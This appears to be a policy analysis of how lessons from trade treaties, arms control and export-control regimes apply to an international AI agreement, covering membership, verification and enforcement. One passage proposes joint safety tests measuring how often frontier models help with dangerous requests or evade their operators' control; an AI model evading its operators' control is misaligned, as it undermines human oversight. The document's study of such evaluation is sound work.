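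How much a newcomer adds depends heavily on what it would have done outside the agreement. If it would have regulated its own developers at 0.5 anyway, the starting score is 0.715, and admitting it at 0.6 adds only 0.015. Downs and colleagues make this point about depth. A government that joins and then does roughly what it had already planned extends the agreement's formal coverage but adds very little safety.

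The advice reverses in the last column of the table, which assumes that the least restrained frontier developer decides the outcome. The founders' strict rules then protect no one while the other state stays out, so the founders lose nothing by relaxing those rules if that is needed to admit it. Admitting it raises the score from 0 to 0.6, even if every other member has to relax its rules.

### Additive and weakest-link risk

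Economists call a danger additive when it depends on the total of all participants' contributions. Greenhouse gases are the usual example, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A weakest-link danger depends on the worst performer. For example, a sea wall with one low section will let in the flood however high the rest is.

The fact that a single engineered epidemic or runaway system could harm the whole world isn't enough to put AI in the weakest-link group. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is 4.9%, close to the 5% you get by adding their risks together. Halving the risk at any one developer lowers the total by about half a percentage point, so the risk is very nearly additive.

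If four of the developers have a risk of 0.1% each and the fifth has a risk of 5%, the total is 5.4%. Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers the total by 0.2 percentage points, while halving it at the fifth lowers the total by 2.5 points. The weakest-link picture is a good approximation in this case because their risks are so unequal.

The most useful evidence would therefore show how much the danger varies between developers. Governments could run the same safety tests on frontier models from different countries and compare how often each model helps with a dangerous request or evades its operators' control. Incident reports could show whether serious accidents rise in proportion to the compute in use or cluster at a few companies. If accidents rise with compute, the additive score in the table is a reasonable guide and founders should be reluctant to weaken their rules,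 but if they cluster, bringing the worst performers into the agreement matters more.

The damage one careless developer can do also depends on defences. If laboratories that make DNA to order screened every request, and software companies fixed most flaws before anyone exploited them, that developer could do less, and harm would depend more on how many dangerous models were in use. Open-weight models make a single developer matter more, since one release can undo the restraint of all the others.

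The answer could also depend on the type of agreement. New members mostly strengthen an agreement to share incident warnings, since each contributes reports and one that sends few doesn't reduce what the others receive. A halt to training is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one developer that carries on can defeat its purpose. The risk of a weak link is a reason to keep states out of a joint project, since each new partner gives thieves another set of computers from which to steal the shared model. Keeping a state out of a training limit doesn't offer the same protection, because a reckless developer endangers everyone whether or not its government belongs.

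### What happened to trade agreements as they grew

Researchers can test the trade-off statistically for trade agreements, because they can measure how much members trade with one another. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, asked whether the GATT and the WTO did less for trade as they admitted more countries. They used a gravity model, the standard way to estimate expected trade between two countries from their characteristics. Their main data cover 681,086 yearly trade flows between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. They estimated how much extra trade went with joint membership, and whether that amount changed with the number of members.

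The increase in trade associated with membership shrank as both the GATT and the WTO grew. In 1948, when the GATT had ten effective members, membership was associated with about 20% more trade between any two of them. By around 1964, when it had about 60, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO began in 1995 with 98 effective members and an effect of about 48%, which was also indistinguishable from zero by 2005, when it had about 148.

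Bearce and colleagues blame deciding by consensus. Every additional member could block new rules, and under the GATT any member, including the loser of a dispute, could block the ruling. The WTO changed this so that members could reject a ruling only by consensus. But they still needed consensus to appoint appeal judges, and by December 2019 American vetoes had left only one of the seven judges in office.

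The evidence of a decline is weaker for the GATT than for the WTO. When the researchers switched to a stricter method that also counts pairs of countries with no trade, they found no GATT effect at any membership size, and so no decline, but the WTO's effect still declined. With a less strict method, both effects appeared to shrink, although the GATT's never disappeared.

A bigger problem is that both organisations grew over time. The researchers controlled for yearly changes in each country's overall trade, but anything else that gradually made membership less valuable would look the same as an effect of size. For example, regional trade agreements might have taken over some of the organisations' role, or later members might have had less to gain. Earlier studies that compared different organisations, instead of following one as it grew, found little sign of a trade-off.

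Rules also seem to matter more than size. The WTO with 98 members had more than twice the effect of the GATT with ten. Bearce and colleagues attribute the WTO's greater depth to an exceptional use of American and European power, which pushed through a stronger agreement despite the consensus rule. For AI, the decision rule is therefore at least as important as the membership list. A council will get weaker with every government that joins if any of them can veto an inspection, but it might not if inspectors can act unless a majority stops them.

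Countries in a trade agreement can limit its benefits to members by keeping tariffs high for outsiders, but reducing the risk from AI also protects countries that haven't joined. Free riding is therefore a more serious problem for AI safety than for trade, and a study of trade provides little evidence about it.

### Ways to loosen the trade-off

The simplest remedy is to give members different obligations, and the Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to do so. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Gilligan notes that it did not require members to bring their emissions to the same level. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of global CFC consumption. The United States and its democratic allies now have about the same share of AI compute. Nearly every other country joined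 the protocol later.

Members can also pay reluctant states to join. In Barrett's game, a fourth state loses 1.5 by joining, while the three existing members gain 1 each. Each member could pay it 0.5 and still gain 0.5. But a four-member agreement can survive a departure, so each of the original three would now gain by leaving while the others continue. Payments work only if the payers commit to staying. They also create another free-rider problem, since every country would prefer another to provide the money. For AI, the payment could be advanced chips, access to data centres or help with testing, all of which members can stop supplying if the recipient breaks its promises.

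Trade measures against outsiders change the same calculation by making it less attractive to stay out. Once an agreement has at least three members, an outsider in Barrett's game is 1.5 better off staying out than joining. A penalty slightly greater than 1.5 would therefore bring in all ten states. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members in the chemicals it controls. Barrett considers this mechanism crucial, and points out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had nothing like it. Montreal's restrictions also discouraged companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty.

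A penalty deters only if members would impose it, and Barrett argues that they will not if imposing it hurts them more than overlooking the offence. A threat to restrict chip exports may be more credible than a threat to restrict most other trade, since many American officials want to limit chip sales to China anyway. But if China expects the restrictions to continue whatever it does, they give it no reason to join. They become an incentive only if the United States is willing to lift them if China joins.

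The Montreal Protocol was also an easier case than it looks. Downs and colleagues classify it as shallow because most of the reduction in emissions came before governments ratified it. Barrett's explanation is that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The treaty mainly served to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving elsewhere. No government has concluded that it should stop training frontier models even if others continue, so an AI agreement of any depth would have to overcome a temptation to defect that the Montreal Protocol's founders hardly felt.

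The last device is a minimum-participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. This reassures governments that they will not be restraining themselves alone. It can also discourage free riding if the threat to abandon the agreement is believable. Suppose the ten states in Barrett's game agree to cooperate only if all of them join. If one refuses, the other nine would each lose a gain of 6.5 by giving up, so they will be strongly tempted to go ahead without it. The state that refuses can expect this, and would gain 9 as an outsider, compared with 7.5 as a member. The threat is more believable under a rule that requires three members, because if only two joined, they would do better not to cooperate.

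A strict rule that governments do stick to can be worse. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 listed states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. The negotiators wanted to include every country able to build a bomb, but this requirement gave each of the 44 a veto. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified, so the treaty has never come into force.

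An AI treaty could set its threshold for taking effect as a share of the world's AI compute, without naming countries. That would remove most countries' vetoes, but the United States would keep one at any threshold above 28% because it has about 72% of the compute. A threshold of 75% or 80% would let the treaty start without China, while one much above 90% would let China block it.

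## Have rivals kept arms-control agreements without sharing values?

Rival governments have kept arms-control agreements for decades while condemning each other's political systems, but they have also cheated, once on an enormous scale. In Barrett's theory, two states can sustain cooperation if they are patient and each can see what the other is doing. Arms-control agreements have varied greatly in how much each side could see, which helps to explain the mixed record.

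In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI and concluded that any AI agreement would probably need effective verification. The table compares six treaties, including some they studied. None of the six sets conditions on how members treat their own citizens.

| Treaty | Members | What it covers | Checks | Record |
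|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements (1972) | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Launcher limits held while warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States, Soviet Union | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors, satellites | Both sides destroyed their missiles; collapse in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspectors, data exchange, satellites | Inspections stopped in 2020; expiry in 2026 |
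| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 191 states | Spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Almost every state | All biological weapons | None | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 states | All chemical weapons | Inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stocks; some kept or made others |

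### Limits between Washington and Moscow

In May 1972 the US Navy mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Two weeks later President Richard Nixon travelled to Moscow, where he and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One agreement stopped each side from adding launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences, because a country that thought it could block a counter-attack might be tempted to strike first.

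There were no inspectors, but each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. These could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The agreement therefore did not limit warheads, and over the next decade both countries put several on each missile, adding thousands in total. The launcher freeze was also shallow for the United States by the test that Downs and colleagues propose, because the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967. The ABM Treaty required more of both sides, and the Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983. Moscow denied any violation until 1989, then agreed to take the radar down.

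Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and by 1991 their countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors visited bases and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. They used equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar one that the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this equipment as an example of the creative solutions that verification required.

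INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty scheduled. In 2014 the US government accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The treaty worked while inspectors were present, first in the communist Soviet Union and then in Russia under an elected government, and it failed after they left. Much else had changed by then, but Russia's greater political similarity to the United States did not keep the treaty in force.

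New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Strategic weapons have the range to hit the other country's homeland. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that the loss of inspections and data made compliance harder to confirm.

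New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) that Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, and that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range and novel weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, argued for a one-year extension in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026).

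The United States and Russia had been without a treaty before, but that time they were already negotiating a successor. *End of New START*, by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, found no such talks this time. Talks had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

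In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits. On values, the three leaders pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, although the International Criminal Court has a warrant for Putin's arrest. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the analyst Jonathan Eyal says that Putin had escaped "pariah status". Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. An agreement between rivals can therefore improve a government's standing and weaken a norm without making anyone safer.

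### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Washington and Moscow wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. They submitted identical drafts in 1967 because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but had to pursue disarmament. The others agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

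In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, because most members never tried to build a bomb and many relied on a superpower's protection. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted a bomb and never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and compare it with the records. The agency can't punish violations itself, but its 35-member board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Thirteen of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, which gives the most influence to the countries with the most to inspect. Wasil and colleagues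 expect an AI body to face the same problem of balancing the interests of leading powers with those of other countries.

Inspectors can miss sites that a government doesn't declare. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. The agency then went in and found violations, but its position is much worse now. Iran has refused access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but the agency can't verify what has become of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). With further enrichment, that could be enough for ten bombs.

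Iran blames the halt in inspections at its bombed nuclear sites on American threats to attack again, and says that information about its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of "stonewalling", as Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Whoever is right, an attacker could use an inspector's report to choose targets. Governments that admit inspectors to data centres would have the same worry, especially after Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

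Members review the NPT about every five years and try to agree on a statement by consensus, but their last three attempts have failed. The United States blocked the text in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the main obstacle in May 2026 was a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them.

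The 2026 draft also shrank as negotiators looked for words that everyone could accept. The final version dropped an early reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2024, the United States and China had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only two governments had to approve that sentence. Still, the members' legal duties don't depend on these statements, and inspections under the treaty continue in most of the world. *Three Strikes*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that giving up on the treaty is not an option.

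### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. By then Moscow was already building up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat.

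The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet programme but learned its true size only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989. The United States had little to lose under the treaty because Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union had a great deal to lose and cheated. Members later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information, a concern AI companies would certainly share.

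The Chemical Weapons Convention created its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can inspect private chemical plants as well as military sites. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, while it was arming Ukraine against Russia, which had held the other large stockpile.

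Some members still broke the rules. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, through a deal between the United States and Russia. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but later used sarin and chlorine against its own people, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018, a few months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its stockpile. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but this right does little if governments find it too awkward to use, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no such inspection has ever taken place.

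The two conventions have almost the same members, but inspections are probably not the only reason for the difference between them. The chemical ban came after the Cold War, when Moscow was short of money and wanted Western help. A weapon's usefulness matters too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restraint was easier for both kinds of weapon because they are unreliable and often less effective than conventional arms. Inspectors are good at confirming the destruction of thousands of tonnes in known depots, but they are much less likely to find the small amount needed for an assassination.

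### Tying agreements to conduct

The Jackson–Vanik amendment is the classic American attempt at linkage. In 1972 Moscow imposed a heavy tax on emigrants with a higher education, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded by amending a trade bill to deny normal tariffs and US government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration.

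The threat worked better than the law. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating, and about 35,000 Jews emigrated that year. In October 1974 Jackson announced that he expected 60,000 exit visas a year. Soviet leaders had given private assurances through the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, but denied agreeing to any number. The amendment became law in January 1975. Within days Moscow rejected the trade agreement the two countries had signed in 1972, partly because Congress had also capped American loans. About 13,000 Jews emigrated in 1975.

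Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose to about 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 a year by the mid-1980s and rose sharply under Gorbachev. The Jackson-Vanik amendment was in force the whole time, so it can't explain these swings by itself. They follow relations between the superpowers more closely. Supporters reply that the amendment gave Gorbachev a reason to allow more emigration once he wanted Western trade, which is plausible but hard to separate from his other reasons.

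Arms control survived the quarrel, perhaps because Jackson and Vanik had tied emigration to trade and not to missiles. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling later to 2,250. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. The treaty might have failed anyway, since many senators thought it favoured Moscow. Even without ratification, both governments broadly observed its main limits until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them and accused the Soviet Union of violations.

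SALT II's limits could outlast the breakdown in US-Soviet relations because satellites could check most of them without Soviet permission. New START depended more on visits and data exchanges, which Russia withdrew over Ukraine. An AI agreement would be even more vulnerable to a political crisis. Checking what a data centre's chips are computing requires the host's consent, so most of the verification could end suddenly.

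Authoritarian governments use linkage too. China dropped its nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had itself broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

Critics can also bring down an agreement because it covers too little. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive IAEA inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The deal's narrow scope made it possible, but also left it with few defenders in Washington. The Trump administration withdrew in 2018, objecting that the nuclear limits were too weak and that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its part in regional conflicts. The IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the deal at first after the American withdrawal,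 then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

Wars, arms sales and regional influence caused all of these recent breakdowns. None began with a dispute over how a government treated its own citizens. Leaving human rights out of an AI agreement would remove one source of conflict, but not the ones that have done the most damage lately.

### The two readings of Helsinki

In 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, 35 states in all, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered both security and human rights but had no legal force. Soviet leaders had long wanted a conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders, and the Act declared frontiers "inviolable" and ruled out intervention in other states' internal affairs. In exchange they accepted a principle on human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and a chapter on family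 reunions, travel and the flow of information. The signatories also agreed to give advance notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

Critics said the Act ratified Soviet control of eastern Europe. Reagan, who was soon to run for president, opposed it, as did many Americans with family there. The Soviets gained less from the text than these critics feared, because it allowed borders to change peacefully. President Gerald Ford also said that the United States still didn't recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. But Brezhnev could present the Act at home as a triumph, and his diplomats could answer any complaint about prisoners by citing the clause on internal affairs.

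Others credit the Act with helping dissidents. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others set up the Moscow Helsinki Group to report violations of it. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 cited the Act in its appeal for rights. The dissidents could not sue their governments under the Act, but they could point to promises their leaders had signed. The Act also provided for follow-up meetings, where Western delegates raised the cases of individual prisoners year after year.

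For some time the critics seemed right. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, a court sent him to a labour camp, and by 1982 the authorities had forced his group to disband. The case for the Act rests largely on what happened after 1985, when Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and his government began to release political prisoners. Economic decline and Gorbachev's choices did much to end communist rule, and nobody can say what would have happened without the Act. There is much better evidence for the smaller claim that the Act gave dissidents a common text and kept their cases on the diplomatic agenda.

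The rights clauses did not prevent progress on security either. In 1986 the same 35 states agreed in Stockholm to let one another inspect military manoeuvres on the ground, with no right of refusal. Moscow had never accepted such inspections before. This is the best evidence that a single negotiation can make progress on both subjects. But the security agreement took eleven years and a change of Soviet leader, and the human rights clauses would have achieved far less without citizens willing to go to prison for quoting them.

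### What made the limits hold

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. More missiles would have made neither side much safer, so each lost little by giving them up. This mutual vulnerability did more for arms control than any shared belief. A signed agreement did little to restrain a side that felt it alone could gain from cheating in secret, as with Soviet biological weapons.

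Negotiators also limited things they could count, such as missile launchers, which are large, expensive and slow to build. But a limit on one quantity encourages governments to expand another, as they did with warheads after SALT I. A cap on training compute could likewise push developers to improve their models in ways the cap does not limit.

Having only two parties helped as well. Each could respond to cheating by cheating too, whereas a violation of the NPT goes to a Security Council in which five countries have vetoes. But a treaty between two states ends when either leaves, and it becomes less attractive as a third power grows. China has refused to join nuclear negotiations until the United States and Russia reduce their larger arsenals, and its build-up is one reason the United States was reluctant to prolong New START. A deal on AI between the United States and China could also become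 less attractive if other countries caught up.

Shared values played almost no part in these agreements, though trust can make an agreement cheaper. New START dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories required by an earlier treaty, START I. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the expense of monitoring and greater trust between the two countries may both have been reasons. Democracies that already share intelligence could probably accept lighter checks on one another's data centres than on China's.

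The record is also less encouraging for a halt to AI development than for limits on AI systems that both sides already have. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to give up its chance of building one. SALT I came 23 years after the first Soviet test, when each side had thousands of weapons. The ABM Treaty is a better precedent for stopping early, because it kept both countries from building the large missile defences they were considering. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But those defences were expensive and worked badly, and nobody expected to make money from them.

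### Where AI differs

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, because both are scarce physical inputs that few parties handle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature. Baker (2023), one of its more hopeful sources, argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

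Software is a bigger problem. A thief can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, and the developers of open-weight models give copies away. Inspectors could therefore account for every chip in a country and still not know which models its government had. Nuclear arms control has no equivalent problem, because a stolen warhead is missing from wherever it was kept.

Dangerous AI systems are also hard to tell from harmless ones. INF inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, and experts from both countries could check the readings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. Hickey (2024), also covered in the review of the nuclear analogy, concludes from the INF Treaty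 that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes devices that record the traffic between chips, so that inspectors can repeat a sample of the computation and check that it matches what the developer declared. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Its system is still a pilot on a single rack of servers. Even if it works, it would show what a data centre had computed, but not whether the result was dangerous.

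Governments owned the missiles that they limited, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The chemical convention shows that international inspectors can work in private plants, but the American rejection of biological inspections shows that concern for commercial secrets can block a treaty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* offers one author's judgement that AI is harder still to control because it involves two races. If governments settled their military competition, companies would still race for profit, and if companies agreed to slow down, armies would still want better systems.

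AI also changes much faster than treaties do. The SALT II talks took nearly seven years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, it would be about 600 times larger after seven years, and any threshold negotiators chose at the start would be useless. An AI agreement would need a technical body with authority to revise its limits. Under New START, the joint commission needed both governments' consent for every decision, and Russia stopped attending after October 2021.

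Finally, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. American and Soviet leaders had seen what one nuclear explosion did to a city and could calculate what a thousand would do. Experts still dispute whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and a government that doubts this danger has no reason to feel vulnerable to its own systems. It may see AI mainly as a contest it could win, and limits as a sacrifice. Joint testing could change this if scientists on both sides could reproduce the results.

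## What happened when states chose the narrower, stricter agreement?

Governments that could not get their rivals to agree, or preferred not to ask, have often made agreements in smaller groups. Some groups kept technology away from outsiders. Others banned a weapon among themselves and hoped shame would eventually stop everyone else from using it. Both approaches have worked best when the members made or owned what they were restricting.

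### CoCom's veto over sales

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It had no treaty, and it grew to 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China needed a licence from its own government. For the more sensitive items, the government first had to ask the other members for an exception. Any member could stop the sale by objecting, which let each member hold the others to the existing rules. Any member could also block a new rule.

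The allies still argued over how much to restrict. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter list for China and began trading with it on the same terms as with the Soviet Union, and other members followed. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were outside the committee and could have resold Western goods, so the United States pressed them to cooperate by threatening their access to American technology.

CoCom also had no inspectors. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. The licence application described simpler machines. The other members found out only because a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had begun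 to get quieter before the machines arrived.

CoCom's overall effect is hard to judge. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, but central planning was bad at producing them anyway, and Soviet spies stole a good deal of what the committee withheld. A common enemy held the members together more than common values did. Portugal belonged to CoCom while it was a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member under the military junta that ruled from 1967 to 1974.

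### Wassenaar, with Russia inside

The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with Russia among its founders. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes this as a move away from using export controls against a particular group of adversaries. The new aim was to prevent build-ups of arms that could destabilise any region.

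According to the WTO, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement judge applicants on whether they produce arms or industrial equipment, whether they follow the Wassenaar lists, their record on non-proliferation and the quality of their export controls. None of these criteria concerns how a state treats its citizens. The one political promise Russia had to make to join was to wind down its arms sales to Iran. It renounced that promise in 2000, after joining.

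Members of Wassenaar can no longer veto each other's sales, even dangerous ones, because each government decides for itself what to license. A government that refuses to sell certain dual-use goods tells the other members, and a member that approves essentially the same sale within three years has to report the approval. Changes to the control lists still require consensus, so any one member can block a new control.

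Russia has used this power heavily since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Brockmann and Héau report that it blocked American proposals on quantum technologies, and that in 2023 it prevented agreement on chairs and public statements across the three export-control groups it belongs to. The Dutch trade minister expected Russia to veto any proposal on equipment for making advanced chips. Members can still agree on minor matters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders. Russia and Ukraine are both among the 42 participating states.

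The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can't expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any attempt would need a unanimous decision, including Russia's vote. When Russia blocks a proposed control, the other members put it into their own laws instead. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing have all entered national and EU law this way.

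In September 2024 the United States began letting American companies export certain sensitive technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave its partners a reason to keep their rules aligned. CSIS counted eleven eligible countries at the time (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology.

This is faster than the official process, in which CSIS says a new item can take up to three years, but it has been patchy. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a good controlled in one EU country could move freely to another that did not control it, and leave Europe from there. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 the EU joined the states adopting controls on items stuck at Wassenaar, which should help close that gap. A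 gap remains outside the group, where many countries have weak controls. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight.

Nobody has replaced Wassenaar, though Americans in particular have proposed it. Many countries' laws refer to its lists, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have similar controls without being members. CSIS adds that European governments worry a new group would be openly aimed at China. Wassenaar also has difficulties besides Russia. SIPRI notes that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

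China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to Wassenaar and two similar groups, but it is still outside all three. Members doubted its record on proliferation, the applications stalled and China lost interest. It has since built its own export controls, which go far beyond the agreed lists, especially on critical minerals, and has used them against the United States and Japan. SIPRI suggests reviewing the old applications, in the hope that membership would draw China back towards common standards. That might work, but Russia's membership shows the risk of having a rival inside. Founders of an AI agreement who want to admit a rival should first decide how to expel a member, and should let willing members adopt stricter rules without everyone's consent.

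### The exception for India

Brockmann and Héau recount that India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led seven supplier states to begin coordinating their exports in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992, the group required any buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India, which had a weapons programme, refused.

In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a partner in Asia, offered it civilian nuclear trade. That required a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, and they wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another bomb. They gave way in September 2008 under heavy American pressure, and the waiver did not include that condition.

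In return for a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It also agreed to continue its voluntary halt on nuclear testing and follow the group's export guidelines. India has not tested since 1998, and it joined the other three export-control groups between 2016 and 2018. Supporters can fairly say that the waiver brought a responsible exporter into the system and put more reactors under inspection.

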